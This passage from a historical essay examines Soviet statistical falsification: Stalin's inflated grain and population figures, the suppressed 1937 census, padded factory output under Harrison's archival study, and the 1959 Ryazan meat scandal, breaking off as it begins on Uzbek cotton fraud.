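Tauger's *The 1932 Harvest and the Famine of 1933* treats the new yields as the basis for procurement quotas. The link was less direct in the first year, because a law of January 1933 had already fixed deliveries at 0.5 to 3.3 centners per hectare, depending on the region, and forbidden local officials to ask for more. The inflated yields made these deliveries look like a smaller share of the crop. At the highest rate, a farm with Ukraine's official yield would have delivered 29 per cent of its crop, while one with the yield from the farm reports would have delivered 41 per cent.

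### Eight billion poods

Stalin used the new figures in his speeches. On 1 December 1935 he told a meeting of combine-harvester drivers that the country would gather more than 5.5 billion poods of grain that year (about 90 million tonnes), enough to feed everybody fully and leave a reserve (Stalin 1935). The official harvest for 1934 had been 89.4 million tonnes, of which 67.7 million reached the barn.

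In 1935 Stalin called for a future harvest of 120–130 million tonnes. In 1952 Georgy Malenkov, one of his chief lieutenants, told a party congress that the country had harvested 8 billion poods, or 131 million tonnes, and had solved its grain problem. The reported harvest met Stalin's target, but the Marxist writer Tony Cliff called it a "paper victory". If a quarter of the crop was lost on its way to the barn, as in an ordinary year, the farms stored about 98 million tonnes. A Soviet economist wrote in 1953 that the 1952 harvest was 95 per cent above the average for 1910–14. After the same allowance for losses, the gain would have been about 46 per cent.

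Khrushchev abolished the system after Stalin's death, and from 1956 Soviet statisticians revised the figures for 1933 and later years. They cut the 1933 harvest to 68.4 million tonnes but left 1932 at 69.8 million, which was also inflated. The corrected series therefore showed a larger crop before the famine than after it, although the 1933 harvest was in fact much better.

### The census of 1937

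Stalin's claims about population were easier to disprove, because a census could count the people. At the party congress of January 1934 he announced that the Soviet population had reached 168 million by the end of 1933. The internal estimate for that date was 160,465,200, and the population had fallen during the year. Forced collectivisation and the famine had killed about 7 million people. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* (Tolts, 2001) draws on the memoirs of Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical administration at the time. Kurman wrote that Stalin added about 8 million on his own initiative. When the head of the administration later raised the matter, Stalin told him that he knew which figure to give. Kurman wrote long afterwards, but the internal estimate supports his account of the size of the addition.

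In December 1935 Stalin claimed that the population was growing by about 3 million a year. At that rate, the 168 million he had reported for the end of 1933 would have grown to 177 million by January 1937, when the government held its first census in over ten years. The enumerators counted 162,003,225 people.

Ivan Kraval (1937), who now headed the statistical administration, reported the result to Stalin and Molotov on 11 February and tried to make it acceptable. He stressed that the population had grown by 15 million since 1926, faster than in Britain, Germany, France or the United States, and that the urban population had doubled. He blamed the gap between the count and the expected figure on registry offices that had recorded births and deaths badly. He was partly right, because registration had almost collapsed in some areas during the famine. His office also received no reports of executions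 or of deaths among prisoners and exiles.

Kraval listed Kazakhstan, rural Ukraine, the Volga regions and the Russian parts of the North Caucasus among the places with unfavourable population figures. In Ukraine's Dnepropetrovsk region, the rural population had fallen by 26.3 per cent since 1926. He attributed such figures to the fierce resistance of kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants whom the party had deported, and did not mention the famine.

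The authorities declared the census defective, classified its results and destroyed much of the material. *Censuses on the brink of the War* (statmuseum.ru) reports that Kraval was executed by firing squad on 26 September 1937 and cleared only in 1956. According to Tolts, three successive heads of the statistical administration were executed in 1937–39. Many more statisticians were arrested.

The 1937 census count was sound, and later demographers have raised it by only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent, to at most 162.8 million. In *The Lost Census*, von Geldern writes that statisticians had projected a population of 186.4 million. But he puts the increase since 1926 at only 7.2 million, less than half the figure in Kraval's report, so his numbers should be treated with caution.

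### The replacement of 1939

The government held another census on 17 January 1939. In March, before the statisticians had finished their work, Stalin told the next party congress that the population was 170 million. The statistical office's new leaders had to produce a matching total, and Tolts's *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* explains how they did it.

Officials running the 1939 census first added people from "control forms", which enumerators filled in to catch anyone they might have missed. Many of these people had probably been counted already. The officials then raised the total by another one per cent for a supposed undercount. The published result was about 170.5 million, and Time reported Pravda's boast that no other country could match such growth. The demographer Andrei Volkov, who worked for many years in the state statistical service, put the real count at 167.6 million.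 Other specialists prefer 168.3 to 168.9 million. By Volkov's figure, the Soviet Union in 1939 still had fewer people than Stalin had claimed for the end of 1933.

The statisticians also reassigned the census forms of 758,743 prisoners held in camps in northern and eastern Russia, counting about half in Ukraine and half in Kazakhstan. This disguised the losses in the two republics and the number of prisoners in the camp regions. The transferred prisoners made up 6.1 per cent of Kazakhstan's official population and 1.2 per cent of Ukraine's.

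The statistical agency proposed another census for 1949, but Stalin refused. A famine in 1946–47 had killed about a million people, and the government no longer published even the total population.

### Who was deceived

Stalin was almost certainly not deceived about the population. He chose the figure of 168 million, and Kraval sent him the true count before the census was suppressed.

The evidence on grain is mixed. Davies and Wheatcroft conclude that Stalin and the Politburo overestimated the harvests of 1931 and 1932 and based their collection plans on the mistake. They also conclude that Stalin was fully informed about the famine, partly through secret police reports. Tauger thinks the leadership never fully understood the crisis and acted inconsistently as a result. The two views conflict less if Stalin misjudged the crop in the summer of 1932 but knew by the following spring that people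 were starving.

From 1933 planners had better figures than the public. Statisticians drew up secret grain budgets that compared the harvest with the amounts used for seed, food and fodder, sold at market and delivered to the state. The official harvest exceeded these known uses, so they entered the difference as "losses" and as *nevyazka*, a Russian term for a discrepancy. In one budget, these deductions reduced the 1932 harvest from 69.8 to 56.8 million tonnes and the 1933 harvest from 89.8 to 73.2 million. The statistical office also printed the farm reports in a handbook marked as not for publication. None of this proves that Stalin read the budgets. Even in secret papers, he and his closest colleagues wrote little about the reasons for their decisions.

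Some foreigners recognised at once that the harvest figures were unreliable, because Osinsky had explained the method in public. *Russia's Harvest in 1933* (1934), a report by the Observer's Moscow correspondent printed in a New Zealand newspaper in May 1934, rejected the flat 10 per cent deduction as unproven and argued that a record crop was inconsistent with continued bread rationing. Wheatcroft (1981) notes that the leading Western experts of the time refused to accept the sharp rise in output after 1933.

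The inflated figure for 1932 misled people for longer. Robert Conquest, whose 1986 history of the famine was widely read, relied on it when he wrote that the 1932 crop was no worse than that of 1931. In 1951 a former head of a regional statistical office, writing in Munich as "P. Galin", explained that the control forms had inflated the total in the 1939 census. Vasily Marchenko, an economist who had used the census results in Ukraine, replied that falsifying the basic totals would have been too complicated and risky even for Soviet statisticians. Most specialists abroad agreed with Marchenko until the archives opened.

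## Padded output in Soviet factories, 1943–1962

Stalin and his colleagues chose the inflated harvest totals of the 1930s themselves. In industry, false figures usually started with factory directors, who lost a large bonus if output fell even one per cent short of the monthly plan target.

### How a director hid a shortfall

A factory with a target of 100 machines might have finished only 95 when the month ended. The mildest remedy was to count goods finished in the first days of the next month. Soviet émigrés told the American economist Joseph Berliner that managers often "prolonged" the month in this way. The émigrés described making up a figure as a serious crime that few people risked.

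A factory that reported five machines it had not built needed documents for them. G. P. Sveshnikov studied more than 100 criminal cases of padding in his Soviet legal thesis, *Расследование дел о приписках в государственной отчетности* (1969), and found that officials mostly falsified the documents supporting the report. They wrote a slip that recorded the machines as being in the warehouse, an invoice for their sale, work orders to pay the men who had supposedly built them, and a record of the materials supposedly used. Some also made false entries in the quality inspectors' register. The director normally organised the fraud and his subordinates carried it out, so storekeepers, foremen and accountants knew of it, and a share of the bonus helped to keep them quiet.

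The customer also had to keep quiet. When it signed for machines that had not arrived, it in effect lent them to the factory. Harrison notes that a customer who refused could expect worse treatment later. Local party secretaries often helped, as the one in Chelyabinsk did for tank factory no. 255 in 1943.

The factory eventually had to deliver what it owed. If a single accident had caused the shortfall, the factory could stay five machines behind for a long time. But if it could build only 95 machines a month against a target of 100, the next month it used the first five to settle the old debt and had only 90 left for the new target. After six months it owed 30.

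### What customers noticed

This growing debt was the main limit on padding. A customer had its own target to meet and could not meet it with steel or engines that existed only on paper. It might overlook a two-week delay, but could stop doing so overnight if its own target rose.

Directors therefore did better when customers could not easily prove that anything was missing. A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers. A furniture factory valued its output at provisional prices, higher than those the authorities later confirmed. A brick factory near Moscow, which the interior ministry ran with forced labour, counted more than a third of a million bricks that nobody had graded.

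Housing was especially easy to pad because the officials who accepted a building did not have to live in it. In December 1960 the leaders of Chelyabinsk certified as finished 36 blocks of flats with 50,000 square metres of floor space. Many had no floors, plaster or heating, and some had no roofs. The city had done much the same in 1958 and 1959, and repairing the housing added in those years cost 27 million rubles. In 1959 the city's executive had cut its own building plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a bonus of a million rubles. The residents' anger made the affair public. The provincial party at first defended those responsible, but the city's first secretary eventually lost his job and his party membership.

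Some buyers colluded fully in the fraud, almost always in farming. In November 1960 officials in Ukraine's Ovruch district gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes that the farms were to deliver in the spring. The state paid 340 rubles a tonne. The potatoes never came, so the farms bought them back at the retail price of 700 rubles. On paper, the farms had met their target and the procurement office had made a purchase and a profitable sale. The farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and people in the industrial east of Ukraine went without the potatoes.

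### Why claims stopped just above 100 per cent

The bonus rules and the way planners set targets both shaped these claims. A director at 90 per cent gained nothing by claiming 98, because the bonus began at 100. Overfulfilment earned more money but raised the next target, because planners treated each year's result as the minimum for the next, a practice economists call the ratchet.

Suppose planners set each target three per cent above the last reported output. A director who makes 95 machines and claims 100 must produce 103 in the next period, while one who claims 110 must produce 113. If the first director's output does not grow, the shortfall rises from five machines to eight. Kozlov (2025), in *Искажение информации в экономике*, describes this happening on a national scale, as planners responded to false reports of success by raising targets.

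Harrison's evidence fits these incentives. In the 16 frauds for which he knows what percentage of the target the director claimed, every claim was at least 100 percent, and the median was 100.9. The sample is small, and these percentages don't show how much the directors exaggerated, since one who had made only 75 machines also claimed 100.

### The cases in the archives

Harrison's *Forging Success* uses two sets of files. The first contains short summaries of 59 trials held after the secret decree of July 1946 against padding. The second comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. Between 1943 and 1962 the commission looked into 101 complaints of padding and found 88 justified. Together the files cover farming, construction and timber as well as industry.

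| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average number per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest number in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud, as share of target | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state (rubles) | 124,000 | 1,675,000 |
| Median loss to the state (rubles) | 20,000 | 329,000 |
| Average private gain (rubles) | 80,000 | 171,000 |
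| Average distance from Moscow (km) | 1,675 | 807 |

The average public employee earned about 570 rubles a month in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961, so the median fraud in the trials cost the state about three years of that wage. The money figures cover only some cases; private gain, for instance, appears in 20 trials and 11 party investigations.

These frauds were probably more serious than most. The Russian justice ministry summarised about a quarter of its 121 trials, and the party commission took up only a small part of the complaints it received, so both may have picked the serious cases. Former Soviet employees told Western researchers that padding was common but usually small, and one explained that "nobody complains about small errors."

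Harrison estimates that the true number of petty frauds was at least a hundred times the recorded number. He bases this partly on surveys of scientists, in which 2 per cent admitted to inventing data and 34 per cent to lesser malpractice. Soviet managers may have behaved quite differently, so the estimate is little more than a guess. Still, Moscow very likely never learned of most padding, since the campaign of 1946–47 produced only 160 trials in a country with tens of thousands of factories and farms.

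He also infers that groups of three to five people hid their frauds best, because the files contain fewer of them than he would expect. Groups of this size were large enough for buyers, accountants and superiors to vouch for one another, and small enough to keep a secret. This inference depends on his assumption about how many such groups there were to begin with.

### Who escaped punishment

During the campaign, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted for padding between October 1946 and January 1947, sent most of them to prison, and sentenced four to death. In the cases Harrison studied, men typically received three years. Each additional accomplice added about five months to the average sentence and more than a year to the heaviest.

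The party commission was far more lenient, although its cases involved more people and much larger losses. In four out of five cases, it imposed a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. It considered prosecution in only one case in seven. The penalty was not measurably related to the size of the fraud. Prosecutors sometimes dropped charges because the offender had changed jobs.

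More than half of the party investigations, but fewer than a tenth of the trials, came from the fifth of the population that lived nearest to Moscow. Among those tried, each doubling of the distance from the capital added about seven months to the average sentence. Harrison suggests that managers near Moscow had friends in the elite or ran factories the leadership could not do without. He measured where people worked, not whom they knew, so his figures cannot separate the two explanations.

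Leaders had other reasons to be lenient. Experienced managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned from the purges of the 1930s how damaging it was to lose them. Directors regularly had to break rules to meet the plan, and investigators could not easily tell a loyal rule-breaker from a selfish one. Some superiors preferred subordinates with a guilty secret because they were easier to control. And if a target was impossible, a false report let leaders avoid admitting their mistake.

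### The decree of May 1961

In early 1961 the Ryazan meat fraud forced the leadership to act. On 19 May the party's Central Committee sent a secret letter to its local branches. The CIA obtained a copy, and its *CC/CPSU Letter and Accompanying Resolution Concerning the Eradication of Fraud* (1961) is a full translation. Five days after the letter, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the country's highest legislative body, decreed up to three years in prison for padding and other distortions in reports on plan fulfilment.

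The decree applied to anyone whose job included preparing the figures, from directors and chief accountants to foremen. Sveshnikov explains that prosecutors did not have to prove harm to the economy. The offence was complete once the false report reached a higher authority, the statistical office or the bank. He argues that courts should treat padding as theft when managers used it to collect bonuses illegally.

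Kozlov writes that padding was not a criminal offence before 1961, since the Belarusian code of 1948, for example, had no article on it. But courts sent people to prison for it in 1946–47 under a decree that called it a criminal practice. In 1961 padding became a separate offence in public law, with a maximum sentence much lower than the ten years that courts had imposed after the war.

The Central Committee admitted in its letter that officials had protected offenders. A regional leader in Kirghizia had ordered a false entry for 500 tonnes of meat and then become the republic's minister of internal affairs. A district secretary in Moldavia had forced purchasing officials to sign for meat that never arrived. He was reprimanded but given a larger district to run. Statisticians sometimes made "concessions to please local interests", and officials passed letters of complaint to the people accused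 in them.

The committee blamed conceit, careerism and weak supervision. It asked for more competition between workplaces and called fulfilment of the plan an "immutable law" for every enterprise, but it did not propose easier targets or a different bonus system. A director who fell short in June 1961 still faced the same loss of bonus, and now ran a new risk if he lied about it.

The decree seems to have had little lasting effect. The number of cases in the party files fell sharply after 1960, but those files end in 1962. In 1989 a Soviet statistical official told an interviewer that prosecutions were still rare and were mostly of minor figures.

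### How much of Soviet growth was invented

The British economist Alec Nove argued in 1956 that padding might distort the reported level of Soviet output without distorting its growth rate. If managers exaggerate by three per cent every year, each total is too high but the percentage increase from one year to the next is right. Stephen Shenfield, another specialist on Soviet statistics, replied in 1983 that managers probably lied more when targets were harder.

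The party files support Shenfield's view. Cases peaked during the war, again in 1952, and most strongly in 1960. The frauds were also larger in the years when there were more of them, which suggests that fraud itself increased, since more policing alone would normally have uncovered smaller offences. Harrison concludes that padding could distort growth in particular years but probably had little effect on the long-run rate, since a factory that counted October's tanks in September had fewer to count in October.

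Official Soviet growth figures were far too high. They showed industrial output growing more than elevenfold between 1928 and 1950, while most Western estimates ranged from threefold to sevenfold. Economists such as Colin Clark, Alexander Gerschenkron and Abram Bergson thought outright fabrication was unlikely and traced the exaggeration to a flaw in the method, the prices used to value output.

Planners measured most industrial output in the "unchanged prices" of 1926/27, so that factories could not meet targets by charging more. But a product introduced in 1936 had no 1926/27 price. As Harrison explains in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (2000), officials often used the cost of its first small production run instead, after prices had risen several times over.

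Suppose a factory makes 1,000 lathes a year, each counted as 100 rubles in the old prices. It switches to a slightly altered model that costs 350 rubles to build at first, and officials enter 350 as the "unchanged" price. The factory now reports 350,000 rubles of annual output instead of 100,000. Every lathe exists, so no customer complains, and nobody has forged a document.

This hidden price rise differed from padding, though directors exploited both. Planners told factories to convert new prices to 1926/27 levels, and factories chose conversions that left the prices high. When the planners found out, they could not correct the totals because the leadership had forbidden them to lower results it had already announced.

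In February 1987, the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin brought the argument to Soviet readers in an article in the magazine Novy Mir. Official statistics implied that national income had grown more than eighty times since 1928. Khanin and Selyunin put the increase at six to seven times, or a little over 3 per cent a year instead of about 8. In *Economic History of Russia in XX century* (2008), Khanin traces the slowdown in growth back to the late 1950s.

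Western estimates were closer to Khanin's than to the official ones. A December 1987 survey for the RAND/UCLA Center, an American research institute, put growth since 1928 at 4.2 per cent a year, or roughly tenfold in total. For 1950–87, Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, reports that Khanin and the CIA both estimated annual growth at 3.8 per cent, against an official 5.2. They differed more over timing, as Khanin found almost no growth by the early 1980s, while the CIA still found a little under 2 per cent.

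Some critics thought even these figures too generous. In *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?*, Khanin argues that the CIA's method exaggerated Soviet growth. The economist Steven Rosefielde went further, reasoning that a command economy could not have performed so well and that the statistics must therefore have been false. Harrison (2003) replied in *Postwar Russian Economic Growth* that Rosefielde had misread both the facts and the theory.

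None of these recalculations isolates padding, but a rough calculation shows that it cannot explain most of the gap. Between 1950 and 1987, growth of 5.2 rather than 3.8 per cent a year makes reported income about 64 per cent higher than Khanin's. If padding alone had caused this, about two-fifths of the output reported in 1987 would not have existed. Customers missing two-fifths of their steel could not have kept their factories running or stayed silent about the shortage. Hidden price rises could continue for decades because they did not leave customers short of goods.

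### Fear or money

Soviet lawyers and officials usually blamed padding on ambition and greed. Sveshnikov lists careerism, the wish to hide bad management and a mistaken idea of the workers' interests. Kozlov adds fear of punishment by the party and of the workforce losing its bonuses.

There is good evidence that money was a motive for padding. In the trials that record a private gain, it averaged about 140 months' wages, although managers often shared it. Managers in market economies, who have no dictator to fear, respond to similar incentives. In a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey, 6.6 per cent of companies that paid senior executives a fixed salary had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of those where more than half of the pay depended on performance. Companies with such pay schemes may also differ in other ways.

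Money explains the farm frauds less well. Investigators recorded no private gain in any of the 23 cases in which buyer and seller worked together, and Harrison thinks local leaders used the frauds mainly to advance their careers. The leaders may also have taken money that nobody traced.

The timing of the frauds suggests that fear for one's life was not the main cause. The largest wave came in 1960, years after Khrushchev had ended mass terror, when a manager who missed a target risked his bonus and perhaps his post. Under Stalin, fear could also discourage padding, because the courts punished false reports as well as failure. By the spring of 1947, most republics reported at most two padding trials a month. That may mean that managers had become more careful, or only that prosecutors had moved on to the next campaign.

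## Two regional frauds, Ryazan meat and Uzbek cotton

The best-known fraud of the 1960 wave came to light in Ryazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow with 1.46 million people. On 16 December 1959 the province announced that it had sold the state 150,000 tonnes of meat, three times its annual plan target. National newspapers ran the news on their front pages, and publishers had brochures about it translated for other socialist countries. The province's farms had produced about 60,000 tonnes. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs the affair from party archives, including transcripts of the meetings where officials had to explain themselves.

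### How a pledge of 75,000 tonnes became 150,000

Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in milk, butter and meat, which required tripling meat output. He turned to Aleksei Larionov, who had led Ryazan since 1948 and eagerly supported Khrushchev's farm policies. Ryazan had reported tripling its milk yields between 1953 and 1958, and in 1958 it ranked first in the country for milk.

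The milk record was partly false. Officials later dated the start of the cheating to 1954 or 1955. In June 1954 V. P. Zenin became the provincial party's secretary for farming. According to the party head of Ryazan city, Zenin's first telephone call was an order to count three days of July's output in June, because the province had missed its half-year target. Nobody ever measured how much of the milk was invented, but Khrushchev had chosen Ryazan as his model province partly because of inflated figures.

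Soviet provinces could make a public pledge, called a "socialist obligation", to exceed the plan. On 30 December 1958 Ryazan's party conference pledged 75,000 tonnes of meat for 1959. The plan target was 51,000, and the province had delivered 48,400 in 1958. Larionov telephoned Khrushchev to tell him. Three days later Vladimir Mylarshchikov, who oversaw farming in the Russian republic for the Central Committee, arrived in Ryazan and asked for 150,000 tonnes, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf. Larionov announced the new pledge on 3 January, and Pravda printed it on its front page six days later.

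Kometchikov (2022), in *Тульское «рязанское дело»*, a study of the same campaign in a neighbouring province, writes that Mylarshchikov forced the figure on Larionov and that Khrushchev had agreed to it. Khrushchev certainly adopted it, and in February he visited Ryazan, pinned the Order of Lenin to the province's banner and publicly praised the pledge. Larionov told him the province believed in the pledge without hesitation and asked him to believe in it too.

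### The search for cattle

Ryazan planned to meet its ordinary annual target by June 1959 but did so almost two months late. On 1 October it was still 25,000 tonnes short of twice the target. The province reported another 26,300 tonnes over the next ten days, and on 13 October Larionov declared that it had doubled its plan, though too few cattle remained to triple it.

On 16 October Khrushchev received a group of women farm workers from Ryazan at the Kremlin. He told them that if the province counted up and found it would fall a little short, it should honestly say so, and the Central Committee would not condemn it. The remark comes from a January 1961 speech by Averky Aristov, who in practice ran the Central Committee's bureau for the Russian republic. Aristov was defending Khrushchev, but he reminded his listeners that Pravda had printed the remark at the time. Larionov nevertheless vowed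 at the reception that Ryazan would meet its pledge whatever it took, and Khrushchev answered, "We believe you." After that, Larionov could not have admitted a shortfall without disappointing Khrushchev in front of the whole country.

That month Larionov called the district first secretaries together. According to a later account by M. V. Tsyplakov, who ran Shilovo district, Larionov had spoken beforehand to two secretaries he trusted, and at the meeting he asked them first whether they would fulfil the plan. They said yes, the others each agreed when he called their names, and nobody was asked how he would do it.

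Larionov put Zenin in charge of a "meat commission", which bypassed the ordinary party offices and took livestock from farms and households. Members telephoned district secretaries at four or six in the morning to demand more. One official remembered calls at eleven at night ordering 600 tonnes by nine the next morning. K. F. Chachin, Larionov's deputy, warned that slaughtering young cattle would destroy the province's reserves, and Larionov replied that they had given their word. When a finance official asked about deception, Larionov threatened to throw the official out of the window. Officials joked about six hooks in the ceiling of Larionov's office, from which the province's leaders would hang if the province missed its target.

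### Where the 150,000 tonnes came from

The central inquiry of late 1960 broke the claimed total down as follows.

| Source of the claimed meat | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Produced by Ryazan's farms and delivered | about 60,000 |
| Bought elsewhere and delivered | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted as delivered but left on the farms | 31,200 |
| Paper sales | 16,800 |
| Total | about 147,500 |

The items do not quite add up to 150,000, partly because the first is a round figure.

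Agents bought the 39,500 tonnes of meat in neighbouring provinces and even in Moscow's markets and shops. They paid 237 million rubles, or six rubles a kilogram. The purchases were legal and went through the ordinary accounts, so they carried little risk for the people who made them. But they only moved meat from one place to another and did not increase the country's supply.

The 31,200 tonnes of cattle left on farms came from abuse of a sensible rule. From August 1959, a farm could have an underweight animal weighed for the plan and then keep it to fatten. If a bullock weighed 200 kilograms at the end of 1959 and 300 when the farm delivered it in 1960, the farm should have counted 200 kilograms in the first year and 100 in the second. Some farms instead counted the animal's full weight in 1960, and others registered animals that did not exist.

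The government had originally capped this practice at 10,000 tonnes. Zenin claimed that Dmitry Polyansky, the head of the Russian republic's government, had cleared the larger amount with Khrushchev. But Aristov told the province's officials that Moscow had allowed only 10,000 tonnes, and only on state farms. Neither account is conclusive, because Zenin had reason to spread the blame and Aristov to protect Khrushchev.

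Paper sales were outright fraud. A province could keep half of the meat it delivered above the plan and sell it to its own population, usually through rural cooperatives. In Ryazan the cooperatives sold this meat back to the farms on paper, and the farms then claimed it as a new delivery to the state. They could do this with the same meat any number of times. Aristov said that nobody in the villages had bought a single kilogram of it. Each repetition required false receipts and the help of farms, procurement offices, cooperatives, shops and accountants. Gorlizki thinks the figure of 16,800 tonnes is probably too low.

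The campaign left Ryazan's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt. At its height, Larionov pledged 200,000 tonnes of meat for 1960, but the province had to use part of that year's deliveries to cover the 1959 shortfall. By Aristov's count, it delivered a total of 168,000 tonnes in 1959 and the first eleven months of 1960, against pledges of 350,000.

### How officials smothered the warnings

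Moscow had signs of fraud from the beginning. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception on eleven state farms. Other inspectors noticed that a meat-processing plant had issued a large number of receipts to many farms on a single day. They took one receipt to the chairman of the collective farm it named, who said his farm had delivered no meat and he did not know where the receipt came from. Other receipts also proved false. Larionov, Chachin and Zenin went to Moscow to complain, and the inspections stopped.

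In October the Russian republic's statistical office became suspicious of the 26,300 tonnes that had appeared in ten days, and on the 15th it sent two officials to Ryazan. Zenin telephoned to protest, Larionov demanded the officials' recall, and the office withdrew them. A Central Committee official recalled that the province's leaders regarded attempts to establish the facts as distrust of their party organisation.

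Larionov protected N. N. Kabanov, the first secretary of Sasovo district, which had the largest volume of sales that existed only on paper. When a state inspector found irregularities there, Kabanov told Larionov, who had the inspector dismissed. The head of the provincial KGB asked for permission to look into anonymous letters from Sasovo and was refused and reprimanded at the party bureau. According to Kometchikov, Larionov also pressed him to track down people who had written such letters.

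On 8 April 1960 Aleksei Evtyukhin, an instructor in the procurement office of Skopin district, wrote to Khrushchev and the party's control commission, asking, "Where is the meat?" He described how, in three or four days, village shops had bought and sold meat on paper, accountants had gone to the bank and back, and collective farms had met their targets.

Within five weeks, F. S. Ponomarev, the district's first secretary, assembled 43 people. Thirteen of them called Evtyukhin a drunkard and a moral degenerate, citing confidential details of his past that Ponomarev had presumably supplied, and demanded his expulsion from the party. Ponomarev also collected more than 60 signatures from local notables who called the letter slander. Evtyukhin became frightened and withdrew his claims. When the Central Committee later summoned Ponomarev to Moscow, he assured its investigators that the cattle existed.

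Aristov admitted that his office had sent such letters to the provincial party committee for checking, so the accused investigated themselves. He described a reply that some 60 people had signed, including the district party secretaries and collective farm chairmen, and asked, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" But the chairmen had a strong interest in denying a fraud their own farms had taken part in. Aristov placed this reply in Sapozhok district, while the Evtyukhin letter came from Skopin. Either he confused the two cases or officials used the same method twice.

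### Larionov's death and its consequences

By the summer of 1960 there were too many leaks to contain. Larionov was drinking heavily and often stayed away from work. On 13 September a senior party official in Moscow telephoned to prepare for his dismissal. Two days later seven district first secretaries met in a wood outside the city to organise an appeal on his behalf, then dropped the plan. Larionov killed himself on 22 September. Thousands of people came to his funeral and stopped traffic in the city.

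The bureau for the Russian republic discussed the affair on 2 and 3 December. Polyansky, a full member of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, told the meeting that Ryazan had produced 60,000 tonnes and wasted 300 million rubles of state money on the rest. A week later Aristov sent the country's provincial secretaries an account claiming that Ryazan had honestly doubled its plan and cheated only to triple it. This version protected Khrushchev, who had celebrated the doubling at the Kremlin and kept repeating the claim in the weeks that followed. Local officials had misled the leadership about the meat in 1959, but by the end of 1960 at least one member of the Presidium knew that the official version was false.

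The penalties in Ryazan were mild. The party expelled Chachin, Zenin and three other leading officials, reprimanded others and prosecuted nobody. Aristov told the province that the expelled men could earn their way back through honest work. Gorlizki attributes the leniency to the number of people involved, since punishing all of them would have required a purge that the leaders no longer wanted.

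After the Ryazan affair, Khrushchev approved inquiries in other provinces, which set off the largest purge of provincial first secretaries after Stalin's death. Aristov and another Central Committee secretary, Pyotr Pospelov, lost their posts. In January 1961 Khrushchev told the Central Committee that the real deception was promising what could not be done, although he had praised Ryazan's promise himself. The affair also led to a decree in May against padding reports. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev told him that the Ryazan affair was his fault. Mikhail Suslov, another leader of the coup, recalled how Khrushchev had praised Larionov.

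### Why Kirov cheated less

Fear alone does not explain why so many people in Ryazan forged documents. Larionov shouted and threatened, but he rarely punished his district secretaries. In January 1959 he boasted that no party official under him had received a reprimand in five years. Gorlizki identifies eighteen district secretaries whom Larionov had promoted or relied on since the mid-1950s, and fifteen of them were still in post in May 1960. The five districts with the most paper sales all had first secretaries from his inner circle.

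Gorlizki compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming province that supplied Moscow. Kirov's first secretary, Aleksandr Pchelyakov, was obsessed with beating Ryazan and bullied his subordinates at least as much as Larionov did. In April 1960 he raised the province's meat pledge from 130,000 to 180,000 tonnes without consulting anyone. One colleague said Kirov could not have reached that figure even by slaughtering every animal it had.

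| 1959, in tonnes | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Meat bought to make up deliveries | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Cattle counted but left on the farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Paper sales | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

The two provinces bought nearly the same amount of meat. Buying it was legal and needed no accomplices. They differed in how much they used methods that could ruin everyone involved if one person talked. Gorlizki argues that officials would take this risk only with people they trusted. Officials in Ryazan had worked together for a decade and had covered for one another in the milk campaigns.

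Pchelyakov gave his officials no chance to build such ties. Kirov had 42 districts, and he replaced 40 district first secretaries in 1954–55 and another 42 between 1956 and 1959. When one new secretary asked for targets that took account of local conditions, Pchelyakov had seven officials denounce him immediately, and the man lost his job two weeks later. Pchelyakov also ordered the KGB to tap colleagues' telephones. When the first allegations of fraud reached Moscow, he blamed two districts and asked the prosecutor to bring charges. His subordinates informed on him in return. The Central Committee received 5,281 complaints from the province in 1960, and his opponents began their own inquiries into padding before Moscow did.

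A later resolution found padding in 19 of Kirov's 28 districts in 1960, although sales that existed only on paper came to no more than 895 tonnes there in the first half of the year. Figures can be low because nobody investigated, but Kirov had so many informers that its officials probably hid less than Ryazan's did.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Ryazan had made a famous promise to Khrushchev, so a shortfall in 1959 would have hurt Larionov more than Pchelyakov. Larionov could also get inspectors recalled, because Aristov and Khrushchev trusted him. Two provinces are too few to separate the effect of these differences from that of his district secretaries' loyalty. Gorlizki's explanation does account for the loyalty that outlasted Larionov's power, as shown by the meeting in the wood.

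The leaders of Tula, another neighbour of Ryazan, reported a shortfall. They had pledged to double meat sales in 1959, and Khrushchev had awarded the province the Order of Lenin in advance. Officials brought in extra butter from the districts for his visit so that the city would look well supplied. Sales rose by 32 per cent. In January 1960 the first secretary, A. I. Khvorostukhin, admitted that the province had met only 73 per cent of its meat pledge, and concluded that it should pledge even more for 1960.

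Kometchikov traces the reliance on pressure to a shortage of money and machines. Tula asked for an extra 17.7 million rubles for farm buildings in 1959, and the ministry granted 5 million. Its collective farms milked only 14 per cent of their cows by machine. With so little money and machinery, the farms could not triple their output under any provincial leader.

### Uzbek cotton

The Uzbek cotton fraud lasted much longer and cost the state far more. Sharaf Rashidov led Uzbekistan, a Soviet republic in Central Asia, from 1959 until he died in 1983. The historian Riccardo Mario Cucciolla writes in the *Hoover Digest* (2018) that under Rashidov the republic more than doubled its cotton output and grew more than 60 per cent of the Soviet crop. The cotton went to textile mills and to factories making gunpowder and missile propellant. In the five-year plan that began in 1976, Moscow demanded six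 million tonnes of raw cotton a year. Cucciolla describes the target as seemingly impossible, but Uzbek leaders' standing in Moscow depended on meeting it.

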